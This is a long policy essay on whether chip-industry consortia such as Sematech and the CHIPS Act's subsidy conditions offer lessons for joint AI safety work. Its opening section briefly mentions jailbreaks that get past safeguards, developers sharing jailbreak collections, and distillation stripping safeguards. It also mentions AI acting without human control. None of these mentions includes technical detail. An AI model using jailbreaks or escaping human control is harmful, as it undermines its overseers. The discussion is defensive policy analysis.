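The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that the agreement covers weaknesses in AI systems, threats from people trying to steal or tamper with them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Weaknesses include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a system to ignore its safeguards. Dangerous abilities include helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and acting without human control.

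Recipients may use the information only for nine safety or security purposes, such as designing tests or creating training data that fixes a known safety gap. Sematech needed no such limits because its members were supposed to profit from what they learned. The limit on training data looks hard to enforce, because data that teaches a system to handle dangerous requests better may also make it more reliable in general, and a competitor cannot see how a company trained its system.

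The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to develop test data on biology and computer security questions that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Most of this resembles shared tools. The Forum says members have also exchanged information on dangerous abilities, but it gives no examples. It credits the exchange with concrete improvements in safety but gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large they are.

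Developers also cooperate against copying. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg Law, April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts to train rival systems on answers from their own, a practice called distillation. They have an obvious commercial reason, as American chip makers did when they joined forces against Japan. But *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), by the Forum's executive director, argues that the effort also matters for safety, because distillation copies a system's abilities without its safeguards.

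The Forum is far smaller than Sematech was. Meserole told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and testing in almost three years, while Sematech spent about $200 million a year. Neither of the Forum's 2026 documents mentions lending staff, which Sematech's members found very useful. Sharing lists of jailbreaks may not require this, because a developer can try them on its own system. Judging whether a test has missed something takes more experience, which exchanging researchers might provide.

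### What developers keep to themselves

Developers seem to share much less about individual flaws. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which surveyed how developers handle flaw reports, found little evidence that they publish these reports or pass them to competitors, even when competitors' systems might have the same weakness. The survey could have missed some exchanges in the Forum's private channel. A company outside the Forum, such as Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, would not receive that information, although the Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers.

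Companies are also careful about systems they have not released. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems in 2025, they used only publicly available ones. Lawfare suggests they may have feared antitrust scrutiny. Commercial secrecy, which kept Sematech's members from sharing their processes, would explain the choice just as well. This matters for safety because a competitor's findings are most useful before release, while the developer can still fix the system or hold it back.

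Companies' written promises leave them a lot of discretion over what they share. Developers told the White House in 2023 that they would "work toward" sharing information about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's safety policy half marks on sharing with other developers and governments because the policy used phrases such as "may" and "aim to".

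Developers tell governments some things they may not tell one another. Meserole said many have voluntary arrangements with the US government, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced AI systems. These arrangements are bilateral, like Sematech's projects at suppliers' sites. An agency can compare several companies' systems without any company seeing a rival's, but a developer learns about a weakness its system shares with others only if the agency passes it on.

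The US government has planned a wider exchange, an AI information-sharing centre led by the Department of Homeland Security. *AI Integrity* (2026) says it would serve industries that use AI, such as energy and water, not the companies developing the most advanced systems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) favours a dedicated organisation to fill this gap for developers. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels, which would be quicker but would leave the Forum and its members with much of the control over who takes part. Sharing technical methods can also depend on a government sponsor, and the American community for sharing research on chip measurement closed in 2025.

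### Whether antitrust law is still in the way

Companies disagree about how much antitrust law holds them back. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what developers may share. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to work together on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The 1984 Act protects organised research ventures, so it may not cover an urgent warning between two security teams. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan. ProMarket notes that the department cleared several joint efforts by medical suppliers this way during the COVID-19 pandemic.

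A bill introduced in July 2026 would go further by exempting companies that share information solely to reduce AI security risks (Senator Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). It would also let companies agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk systems if they gave written notice first.

Most of the controversy is about the companies' request for permission to slow development together, which the Trump administration has dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The phrase implies that the leading companies want to protect their position from competitors. Exchanging tests and warnings is less contentious, and the Forum's members have been doing it since 2025 under existing law. A new exemption for these exchanges would probably help most with companies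 outside the Forum, which lack its legal arrangements.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body for AI safety standards without government oversight, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027. Chip makers have successfully set joint standards before. In the 300-millimetre project, they agreed to accept only two systems for carrying wafers through a factory, down from ten in the previous generation. But those standards applied to suppliers, who had to comply or lose their biggest customers. The AI companies would be writing standards for themselves, and no customer would have similar power to enforce them by refusing to buy.

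## How chip consortia handled workplace and environmental safety

Chip makers readily set joint standards that saved them money, such as those for wafer carriers. Protecting workers and neighbours from chemicals was a harder test of cooperation, because it cost money and did not obviously sell more chips. Sematech's environment, safety and health programme is the closest precedent for a joint AI body that does safety research. But it began about five years after the consortium's manufacturing work, and campaigners, health researchers and regulators probably did more than the subsidy to bring it about.

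### Reforms before Sematech

Silicon Valley's chip makers used over 500,000 gallons of solvents in 1980, and about four times that volume of acid, as Lécuyer reports in *From Clean Rooms to Dirty Water* (2017). Their clean rooms kept dust off the chips but did little to protect workers. Exhaust stacks were often close to the air intakes, so the ventilation drew fumes back into the building, and some companies recirculated the air to save energy. Volunteers with no training in industrial hygiene ran the safety committees, and factory managers could overrule them. California officials found in 1980 that the industry's illness rate was three times the state average.

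Labour activists who wanted to unionise the plants campaigned against toxic solvents, asked federal agencies to investigate and sued companies on behalf of injured workers. They never unionised the industry, but companies responded by hiring safety engineers and sharing best practices with one another. Injuries and illnesses fell significantly in the first half of the 1980s. These rivals shared safety methods before Sematech existed and without a subsidy, because they all faced the same threat.

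Once companies tracked their chemicals more carefully, they discovered that underground tanks had leaked solvents into the region's groundwater. Silicon Valley came to have more sites on the federal Superfund list of polluted places than any other region. Lécuyer gives labour activists more credit for these changes than earlier historians did, but in all these accounts the pressure came from outside the companies.

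### Sematech's first five years

Congress knew about the leaks when it funded Sematech in 1987, and could have made worker protection a condition of the grants. The law, in the U.S. Code's *Cooperative Research Program*, sets conditions on matching money, audits and the transfer of technology, but none on workers' health or the environment. It also provides for a 16-member advisory council of six federal officials, nine representatives of chip makers, their suppliers and their customers, and one academic. Neither the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nor the Labor Department, which enforces workplace safety rules, has a seat.

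Congress repeated the omission 35 years later in the CHIPS Act. Joseph LaDou, a physician who treated electronics workers for decades, complained in a statement published by the Sierra Club (2023) that the act did not mention occupational health and safety.

Sematech's early budgets followed the law's priorities. GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992) breaks down the $287 million Sematech paid outside companies, universities and laboratories between 1988 and 1992.

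| Programme | $ million |
|---|---|
| Lithography | 108.0 |
| Universities and national laboratories | 55.9 |
| Layers of metal wiring | 53.0 |
| Factory software and automation | 25.4 |
| Contamination-free manufacturing | 12.8 |
| Other | 31.9 |
| Environment, safety and health | No entry |

"Contamination" here meant particles that ruin chips. GAO also divided the 1991 salaries of Sematech's technical staff by programme, and that breakdown has no safety category either.

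Sematech did do safety work, despite the missing entry. By the start of 1992 it had demonstrated a way to reprocess used acid and had replaced some hazardous gases, including arsine, with safer materials, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Getting Silicon Valley Behind a Green Chip*. Arsine is a very poisonous gas, and the solid arsenic that replaced it cannot leak from a pipe and spread through a room. Reprocessing also made the acid purer, which chip makers wanted anyway.

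### The campaign of 1992

The Campaign for Responsible Technology, a coalition of community, labour and environmental groups, wanted more than these projects, and in early 1992 it urged Congress to make the environment an explicit goal of Sematech, with its own budget line. The timing was good because Congress was about to decide whether to renew Sematech's subsidy, and LSI Logic had just announced that it was leaving the consortium.

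Sematech's managers responded erratically. They met the campaigners in August 1991 but did not answer a request for details of the dangerous substances the consortium used. In September, after a local organiser criticised Sematech in the press, the managers wrote that they would not continue the dialogue. In November, on the day the campaigners published their letters to two members of Congress, Sematech wrote that it was still open to talks, but it did not provide the details they had requested.

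The campaigners were asking Congress to reserve part of Sematech's grant for environmental work, and the main research provisions of the defence laws passed that October do not settle whether it did. Sematech's grants came from the defence agencies' research money, which U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-396* (1992) appropriated for fiscal 1993. The relevant paragraph of that law reserves sums for dozens of purposes, including $25 million to explore electric vehicles and $2 million for a small college in Rhode Island, but nothing for Sematech. The main research provisions of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1993* (1992) set aside $200 million for a separate environmental research programme, but nothing for Sematech's environmental work. Congress also gives such instructions in other parts of these laws and in committee reports, so it may have reserved money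 there.

Sematech began its environment, safety and health programme in 1993, according to Remke, Huang and colleagues (2009) in *Addressing ESH issues for the global semiconductor industry*. They worked on the programme but give no figure for its cost. GAO's report also omits Sematech's planned spending on individual programmes from 1993 to 1997, because Sematech treated it as confidential.

Measured from the first public money, safety clearly progressed more slowly than chip-making at Sematech. Federal money reached the consortium in 1988, and by mid-1992 it could make chips with features 0.5 micrometres wide using only American equipment. It had no dedicated safety programme until 1993. The share of its spending that went to safety is unknown after 1992 and was too small to appear in the accounts before then.

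### Miscarriages and glycol ethers

For years, photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on, contained solvents called ethylene glycol ethers. By 1992, three industry-backed studies had found unusually high miscarriage rates among women in chip plants and traced them to these solvents, according to The Verge.

Researchers could detect the harm because miscarriages are common enough to count and the plants had suitable comparison groups. Suppose 15 per cent of pregnancies among office staff end in miscarriage, and 22 per cent among fabrication workers. With 400 pregnancies in each group, there would be about 60 miscarriages among office staff and 88 among fabrication workers. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred such studies.

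The remedy was also simple, because chip makers bought photoresist from suppliers. A supplier that found a safer solvent could sell it to all of them, so no company fell behind its competitors by switching. By April 1996 most manufacturers had voluntarily stopped using glycol ethers, according to the National Science Foundation's *$10 Million Research Center Aims to Advance Environmentally Benign Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1996), which wrongly describes the chemicals as fluorocarbons. The switch was voluntary in that companies did not wait for a ban, but by then their own studies had found harm and injured workers had sued the industry.

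None of this required Sematech, since the studies came out before its safety programme started and the companies could have changed solvents without it. The industry deserves some credit for paying for research that embarrassed it. But studies like these depend on personnel records that only the companies hold, and companies later became less willing to share them with researchers.

Later health studies are more reassuring, although the industry commissioned at least one of them. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *The U.S. Semiconductor Industry's Environment, Health, and Safety Practices* cites an association-funded 2010 study of more than 100,000 American chip workers, which found no increase in cancer deaths. It also cites a 2017 study of about 4,000 pregnancies, in which fabrication workers who became pregnant after 2009 had no significantly higher risk of miscarriage than clerical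 workers. In 2022 American chip plants recorded 1.1 injuries or illnesses per 100 workers, compared with 3.2 across all manufacturing.

Part of this improvement is a by-product of better chipmaking. Modern machines enclose the silicon wafers and chemicals, mainly to control the process tightly, and this also keeps fumes away from workers. Advances in capability can therefore make workplaces safer without any safety budget, though the clean rooms of the 1970s show that this doesn't happen automatically.

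### The research centres of 1996 and 2009

In 1996 the federal National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, the industry's research arm, opened a centre for environmentally benign chip manufacturing. The University of Arizona led it, with Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Berkeley. The researchers looked for safe replacements for solvents and for ways to use less energy and less of the purified water that rinses wafers. The centre also aimed to train engineers to consider the environment from the start when designing a process.

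The two sponsors each promised the centre $1 million a year for five years, for the announced total of $10 million. Sematech added $750,000 in start-up money, about 0.5 per cent of the consortium's annual budget. Over its five years, the centre cost roughly a tenth of what Sematech had paid outside firms and laboratories for lithography in the preceding years.

Sematech continued its safety work after the federal subsidy ended in 1996. By 2001 the industry's shared roadmap, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, had a separate chapter titled *Environment, Safety, and Health*. The chapter set out technical requirements and possible solutions, so suppliers could plan for safer materials as they did for finer lithography.

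In 2009 Sematech's manufacturing arm opened an Environment, Safety and Health Technology Center in Austin. Its members made more than half the world's chips, and any chip maker or supplier could join. The head of the manufacturing arm said it aimed to keep chip businesses "productive, profitable, and sustainable", Selko reports in *Semiconductor Manufacturers Join Hands for the Greater Green*. Walter Worth, of International Sematech, had similarly argued in 2002 that using resources efficiently also lowered operating costs.

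The centre therefore gave high priority to saving energy, which was in both its members' and the public's interest. One project measured how long vacuum pumps ran unnecessarily. A wafer was inside the machine's chamber only 35 per cent of the time, but cleaning the chamber also needed a vacuum, so the pump could slow down for only about half the time. Some of those pauses lasted 12 seconds, and a pump that could not return to full speed quickly would delay production.

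Even measures with savings like these spread slowly. Remke and colleagues explain that factories were reluctant to change a working machine because they feared it would produce fewer usable chips. Responsibility was also unclear when a factory bought the pump and the main machine separately.

The centre did some work with less obvious commercial benefit. It planned studies with the federal institute for occupational health on whether workers breathed in tiny particles from the liquids used to polish wafers. Remke and colleagues also argued for assessing new materials early in development, because finding a hazard after a factory had adopted a material could expose workers and cause expensive delays for the companies.

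### The agreement on fluorinated gases

Chip makers use fluorinated gases to etch patterns and clean equipment. Some of them, the perfluorocarbons, trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide and stay in the air for thousands of years. In the late 1990s the World Semiconductor Council, a group of industry associations from the main chipmaking countries, set a goal of cutting its members' emissions of these gases by 10 per cent. In 2011 it reported that they had cut them by 32 per cent.

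The figure is impressive because it measures total emissions in an industry whose output was growing quickly. But the figure comes from the industry itself, and a broader measure is less impressive. Greenhouse gas emissions from American chipmaking have been roughly flat since 2005, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association.

The Council is a group of trade associations and did not depend on a research subsidy. But its members had reason to expect regulation, because governments had included perfluorocarbons in the 1997 Kyoto climate agreement. A common target also let companies cut their emissions without giving rivals an advantage.

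Sematech helped mainly with measurement. In 2006 its manufacturing arm published a method for calculating the emissions from each manufacturing process. Three years later the EPA proposed a rule that would make chip plants report their emissions and require the largest to use process-specific figures like these. The rule was easier to comply with because the companies already shared a method. A joint AI body could likewise agree on how to measure a dangerous ability before any government requires the measurement.

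### What the subsidy changed

Public money had its clearest effect through the NSF's $5 million for the university centre, which the industry matched. Sematech's federal subsidy was not enough to start a safety programme or necessary to continue one. Sematech received the subsidy for about five years before it started the programme, and it kept the programme for at least 13 years after the subsidy ended.

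The subsidy may have mattered more as leverage. Campaigners could threaten Sematech's funding renewal, which they could not do to a private company that received no federal money. The threat was weak, since they admitted having little political influence on the issue. On the day the letters to Congress became public, Sematech's managers said only that they remained open to talks, and they still withheld the list of substances.

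The new programme followed the letters, the miscarriage studies and the renewal debate so closely that it is impossible to tell which mattered most. If Congress did reserve part of the grant for environmental work, that was probably the most direct cause. Sematech was also starting a new five-year plan in 1993, and its managers might have added safety research to it anyway. Outside pressure better explains the other safety changes. The reforms of the early 1980s followed pressure from unions and lawsuits, the withdrawal of glycol ethers followed health studies, and the 2009 centre's stated reasons for existing included new American and European regulations.

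### How far the comparison with AI reaches

The most serious AI risks lack the features that made glycol ethers an unusually easy problem for an industry to solve. Researchers studying glycol ethers could count miscarriages within a few years. If ten AI developers each ran a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a catastrophe every year, there would be one catastrophe per century on average, which is too few to show whether a safety method had halved the risk. Developers have to rely on tests and near misses, which can be misleading.

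The injured workers were also identifiable. They could sue, talk to reporters and join campaigns, and their neighbours had a direct interest in clean drinking water. An AI catastrophe could hurt almost anyone, so no particular group has the same reason to organise beforehand. People already harmed by chatbots are more like the chip workers, and developers will probably respond to them sooner than to warnings about catastrophes.

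Every chip maker could replace the same solvent, but AI developers train their systems in different ways, so a fix for one system may not work on another. Some fixes may also make a system less useful to customers. AI developers would then have more reason to delay than chip makers, who put off energy savings in their plants for fear of lower yields.

Newer chemicals are a closer comparison. PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals, have many uses in chipmaking. The industry has phased out two of the most worrying kinds and formed a consortium to look for alternatives to others, but no single replacement is available. EWG's *What the Building Chips in America Act could mean for public health* (2024) reports that tests downstream from chip plants have found both known and unidentified PFAS. In 2026 campaign groups sued the EPA for approving two new chipmaking chemicals. According to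 Earthjustice's *Groups Sue EPA Over Approval of Toxic Semiconductor Chemicals*, the agency had identified possible risks, including cancer and sudden death, but lacked the information to calculate them.

A developer releasing a more capable AI system is in much the same position as a factory adopting one of these chemicals. The hazards are plausible, nobody has measured them, and the company gains by going ahead. Sematech's safety programme gained momentum only after injured people and their allies pressed for it. When a risk has not yet injured anyone, a government funding joint AI research would have to apply that pressure itself, by writing a safety budget into the founding law and giving outsiders a seat on the board.

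## Conditions attached to chip subsidies and what became of them

A safety budget written into a consortium's founding law would help only if officials kept enforcing it. The conditions on Sematech's grants were few and mostly financial, and they stayed in force. The conditions on the 2022 CHIPS Act subsidies were more ambitious, and by 2025 the Commerce Department was dropping many of those that Congress had not written into the law.

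### What Sematech had to accept

Sematech's main conditions were the cap on public money and the yearly audit. Under the U.S. Code's *Grants to Sematech*, the consortium had to write an annual operating plan in consultation with the Secretary of Defense. A commercial auditor then checked whether Sematech had spent its federal money in line with the law, its charter and that plan. The auditor reported to the Secretary, Sematech and the Comptroller General, who heads GAO. GAO assessed the auditor's work for 1988, 1989 and 1990.

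The audits were thorough but narrow. Sematech's members wrote the charter and led the planning, so auditors could find that money had been spent outside the plan, but not that the plan left out something the public needed.

The Pentagon had little power to change the research programme either. According to GAO's 1992 review, Congress limited that power to keep industry in charge. The department could use Sematech's technology as a member would and pass it to defence contractors, but not for commercial use.

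Officials had more influence before they paid. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that oversaw the grants, doubted Sematech's first plan, which put more than 80 per cent of the budget into work at its own site. Before releasing money in May 1988, DARPA got Sematech to promise a detailed operating plan and at least 20 per cent of its budget for outside research. Sematech's members soon turned towards equipment makers, which raised the outside share well above 20 per cent, so nobody had to enforce the spending promise.

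### The eight lessons of 1992

GAO drew eight lessons for future consortia from Sematech's first five years.

| GAO's advice | Sematech's experience |
|---|---|
| Let industry lead, and make it pay at least half | Members set the research priorities and paid at least half |
| Assess the whole industry and agree a realistic plan before public money flows | The first plan overlooked the decline of American equipment makers and promised too much for $200 million a year |
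| Involve senior executives | They pushed for closer tracking, and Sematech cut its active projects from about 60 in 1990 to 37 in 1992 |
| Improve relations between manufacturers and suppliers | 23 of 26 suppliers reported better relations with members |
| Favour work that the whole industry can use | Sematech developed common methods for testing equipment |
| Give small companies some access | Ten non-members reported slight benefits at most |
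| Do not assume that better technology will bring more jobs | Several members were building factories in Europe or Asia |
| Decide how public funding will end | Nobody had |

Sematech's managers accepted most of this but objected to GAO's suggestion that Congress require a plan with milestones. They cited their 1989 change of course as proof that a consortium needs flexibility. GAO answered that a consortium could start with a plan and revise it later.

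None of the eight lessons covers a goal that members do not share. GAO wanted companies to lead because they knew their own manufacturing weaknesses and had their own money at stake. Neither reason applies to AI safety when the harm would fall mostly on outsiders.

### The CHIPS Act's conditions

Each company that wins a factory subsidy signs its own contract with the Commerce Department. Congress put some conditions in the law, and the department under President Biden added others when it wrote the contracts. The table's first two columns are based on the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives*, and the third is based on GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) and Intel's amended contract.

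| Condition | Where it sat | What happened by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No major expansion of chipmaking in China for ten years | Statute | Commerce kept it, even for Intel |
| No joint research or licensing of sensitive technology with certain foreign entities | Statute | Commerce kept it, even for Intel |
| Training, and programmes for disadvantaged workers | Statute in outline, contract in detail | Commerce loosened the details for some companies |
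| Childcare for employees | Contract | Commerce removed it from some awards |
| Sharing unexpectedly high profits | Contract | Commerce removed it for two projects and revised it for a third |
| Deadlines and clawback for late projects | Statute, with dates in the contract | Commerce moved dates for two companies and dropped Intel's remaining milestones |

In all, the department amended the awards of 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026.

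Congress spelled out the limit on expanding in China in the most detail. A company that wants to do so must first notify the Commerce Department, which has 90 days to decide whether the plan would break the agreement. If it would, the company has 45 days to prove that it has dropped the plan. If it doesn't, the department must recover the entire subsidy, unless it negotiates measures that reduce the risk to national security. Companies may keep existing factories for older kinds of chip, and may build new ones that mainly serve the Chinese market.

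Chip makers tried to narrow these limits before signing any agreements. Congress had left officials to define terms such as "significant transaction", and the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Comments to CPO on Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) asked for changes to both foreign clawbacks. The department published its final rule in September 2023, according to SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy. An AI safety condition would go through the same process, and companies would have ample room to dispute a vague phrase such as "adequate testing".

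The duties to workers were looser. To qualify, an applicant had to show it had "made commitments to worker and community investment", including training and programmes for disadvantaged people. Congress did not mention childcare. The department later agreed to change the funded workforce activities of nine companies. The changes included removing childcare requirements and letting companies move money between activities more freely.

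Contracts for 27 of the first 40 projects included a profit-sharing clause, which required a company that earned much more than it had forecast to hand over part of the excess. A company that wants a large subsidy has a reason to forecast low profits, because the project then seems to need more help. According to GAO, the department hoped the clause would encourage honest forecasts and did not expect to collect money from it. The department later dropped the clause for two projects, but by then it had already set the size of the awards, so the clause may already have had most of its intended effect.

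The awards set three kinds of deadline. Companies could miss a milestone's expected date without penalty, but if they missed its due date, they lost the milestone's payment. If they missed the clawback date for the whole project, the department could demand back what it had already paid. By April 2026, companies other than Intel had completed 24 milestones and missed no due dates, though nine unfinished milestones were behind their expected dates. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) found no factory award that the government had publicly withdrawn or reduced, so the clawback remains largely untested.

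The department moved all of one company's dates. The company wanted to add a project elsewhere that it could open sooner, and the department let it finish two others two years late. By law, the Secretary of Commerce may waive the clawback for a delay only after formally finding that the company could not have foreseen or controlled the cause, and must tell Congress. A company that chose to delay would be unlikely to meet that test, but the agreement to change the dates gave this one much the same relief.

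### What Intel traded for its freedom

Intel agreed to the largest change in its subsidy conditions. Under its November 2024 contract, it was to receive $7.865 billion for six projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. By August 2025 it had received about $2.2 billion, and the rest depended on meeting milestones.

That month the department agreed to pay the remaining $5.7 billion at once. In return, Intel gave the government a 9.9 per cent stake, which also covered $3.2 billion from a separate programme for secure military chips. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, includes the amended contract, in which both sides agreed to release Intel from its obligations as far as the law allowed. The remaining clauses are therefore a rough guide to the conditions Congress had made mandatory.

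The amendment deleted Intel's milestones, profit sharing, reporting duties and the contract's workforce policy requirements. Intel may also spend the $65 million meant for training on construction. It must still use the money only for permitted purposes, avoid certain foreign entities, comply with the China limits and honour the worker commitments that the law required. The clawback for unfinished projects also remains.

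Two of these remaining duties have almost no force. The amendment counts all of Intel's projects as complete once the company has spent a combined $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, and the department treated every project as complete when it signed, so it had nothing left to claw back for lateness, though the clause is still in the contract. A breach of the worker commitments counts as a default only until the completion date, so that duty seems to have expired almost as soon as the parties agreed to keep it.

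The China limits stayed in force because Congress had set them to last ten years from the award. Intel still risks having to repay the money if it breaks them. The worker commitments were in the same law, but Congress had treated them as a test for applicants and set no duration or penalty for them.

The government also gave up much of its ability to monitor Intel. The company no longer has to report progress on the deleted milestones, and GAO had to leave Intel out of its count of milestones. Intel announced that the government's shareholding would be passive, with no board seat or right to information, and that the government would vote with the board on most matters.

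The exchange did well as an investment, with the shares rising in value from $8.9 billion when the government agreed to take them to $44.6 billion on 15 July 2026. But Congress had appropriated the money for factories, and no milestone now obliges Intel to finish the one in Ohio. Payments to Intel made up about 60 per cent of the $13.1 billion that the department had paid out by April 2026. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration might void the deal.

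Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that subsidies of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate. Micron and TSMC raised their planned investment enough to bring their subsidies below 4%, and Micron received another $275 million. GlobalFoundries said the government had not taken a stake in it. The Commerce Department has apparently negotiated case by case, which favours companies with something valuable to offer.

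### The end of Natcast

The research money fared worse than the factory money. By July 2026 the Department of Commerce had cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion Congress provided for research. Almost all of that was the $7.4 billion for Natcast, a non-profit set up in 2023 to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center. The department had awarded it $6.3 billion over ten years for the centre and another $1.1 billion for work on packaging, the step in which manufacturers connect and enclose finished chips.

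Natcast signed its long-term contract on 16 January 2025, four days before President Trump took office. It had 200 member companies and universities and had begun work on three shared research facilities. The Commerce Secretary cancelled the contract by letter that August (Lutnick, 2025). Natcast laid off its staff and closed, and the shared facilities lost their funding.

The letter relied on legal advice from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, published a week later as *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025). Under that 1945 act, a federal agency may set up a corporation to act as an agency only if Congress has specifically authorised it. Congress had told the Commerce Department to establish a centre and run it as a public–private consortium, but had not mentioned a corporation. In the same legislation, it had expressly told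 the Energy Department to create a corporation.

The Office concluded that Natcast was acting as an agency, even though private citizens had signed its papers. The Commerce Department had chosen the committee that picked the trustees, and had given the trustees a 249-page guide with draft bylaws, which they mostly adopted. One trustee had been an adviser to the Commerce Secretary while helping to plan Natcast. Natcast's only job was to spend federal money on a task that Congress had given the department. Lutnick inferred that the contract had been void from the start.

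The argument is serious because GAO's lawyers concluded in 1998 that an agency could not avoid the 1945 act by telling another organisation to set up the corporation. But the Office of Legal Counsel had earlier told the department informally that Natcast was lawful, while warning that the question was close. The new opinion is also the executive branch's reading of the law, not a court's.

Legal doubts were probably not the only reason for the cancellation. Department officials told GAO that they had changed their approach to fit the administration's priorities. For *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*, Zhang (2025) interviewed five people who had served on Natcast's board or overseen it in government. One said that the department's leaders had stopped granting approvals months before the letter, which halted Natcast's research awards and its plans for the facilities.

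Natcast's contract would have been hard to end. Federal contracts usually let the government terminate for convenience, meaning without any fault by the other party. The Department of Commerce complained that Biden officials had left this clause out of Natcast's contract to constrain their successors. The department avoided the problem by calling the whole contract void.

An ordinary contract offered no more protection. In December 2025 the department ended a $285 million award to the Semiconductor Research Corporation for an institute on digital twins, which are computer models of factories and machines. This time it used its right to terminate for convenience. The institute, which had more than 100 members, closed two months later. The department had made both awards in January 2025, with very different exit terms, and ended both within a year.

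### The critics

House Science Committee Democrats (2025) wrote to NIST, the agency in charge of the research money, after it ended the digital-twin award. They warned that few companies would want to work with a body that "cancels its obligations on a whim". They also argued that asking companies for shares would attract start-ups but put off the established companies that lead the industry.

One former Commerce official made a similar point about trust, telling Zhang that companies had spent years helping to design the centre and that many would now choose not to take part. Another thought the country was losing its chance to build its own version of imec. Some officials in both administrations thought the department had too little control over Natcast, while a former board member thought the department's veto over its programmes was excessive.

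GAO criticised the department for cancelling the award before it had a plan to replace it, which led to the loss of at least two years of planning time and $64.1 million in closing costs. GAO did not rule on the legal dispute.

Congress imposed duties on the Commerce Department as well as on companies. The law still requires the department to run the centre as a consortium with industry, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. A new charter of April 2026 puts the centre under the Commerce Department's direct management, but by May officials had not yet approached the Energy Department, the foundation or the Pentagon. The legally required advisory committee had also lapsed. GAO recommended a plan and a timetable for fixing each problem, and the Commerce Department agreed, but GAO cannot force it to act.

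Natcast's closure also weakened a condition on the factory subsidies. Some contracts, including Micron's for New York, required the company to make reasonable efforts to take part in the centre Natcast ran, but for now there is little to take part in. A rule requiring companies to submit AI systems to a particular testing institute would be weakened in the same way if a later government closed the institute.

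### What would keep a safety condition alive

The China limits may have survived partly because both administrations wanted them, but the Intel amendment suggests that the law mattered too. The Trump administration had shown little interest in the worker requirements, yet it kept the part that Congress had mandated, at least on paper. So a safety condition would need to be in the statute, with a fixed duration and a required penalty.

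Congress could, for instance, require any company that takes a subsidy to accept outside safety testing for ten years, and require the government to recover the full subsidy if the company refuses. These requirements would be much harder to bargain away than a rule that applicants must have "made commitments" to safety. They could still fail if officials did not enforce them, as the department's slow progress on the technology centre suggests.

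Bargaining over subsidy conditions favours the company. Suppose a condition requires outside testing that would cost a company $30 million a year for ten years. The company would gladly give the government shares worth $200 million to be released from this $300 million requirement. Officials could report a $200 million gain for taxpayers, while the benefit of the testing would be uncertain and would not appear in their accounts. If Congress set the requirement in law, officials could not trade it away.

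About 72 per cent of Intel's award was still unpaid in August 2025. Officials could have withheld it until the factories were running, but they used it to obtain shares instead. Unpaid money therefore helps enforce a subsidy's conditions only if officials choose to use it that way. For AI safety conditions, a legislature could forbid a department to release the final payment until an independent tester had signed off, and bar it from waiving that rule in exchange for anything else.

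A safety condition also needs a reviewer who is independent of the officials making the deals. The Commerce Department negotiates CHIPS Act contracts, monitors them and holds the shares. The law keeps the department's records on the China limits from the public, though the department must tell Congress of any violation it finds. Outsiders know about most of the changes because Congress ordered GAO to review the programme every two years for a decade. That arrangement survived the change of administration, and it could work for AI safety. Sematech's auditor needed only the accounts, but AI safety reviewers would need technical skill and the right to examine companies' systems.

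### Shares in place of conditions

The department now asks for shares from the start. NIST's *CHIPS Research and Development Office Broad Agency Announcement* (2025) says applicants may have to provide shares, rights to buy shares, licences to their inventions or a cut of their revenue. By July 2026 the department had made three new research awards worth $900 million, all in return for shares. They were SandboxAQ's award, $250 million to I-Pulse for chips that work in harsh environments, and $150 million to xLight. The department also announced preliminary awards of about $2 billion for quantum computing and $874 million for the supply chain for computing equipment, also in return for shares.

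Factory awards have moved the same way. USA Rare Earth, which is building a mine and magnet plants, gave the government shares worth $277 million for a grant of the same amount. For a $1.3 billion loan, it also gave the government rights to buy more shares.

None of the conditions in the incentives law or Intel's amended contract concerns AI safety, and neither do any of the criteria GAO lists for choosing factory projects. The closest they come is cybersecurity, supply chain security and policies against counterfeit chips. NIST's *CRDO Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* (2025) seeks research connected to AI, but its stated purpose is faster commercialisation and "technology dominance". GAO's account of the SandboxAQ award, which pays for work done with AI, mentions shares but no duty to test the AI.

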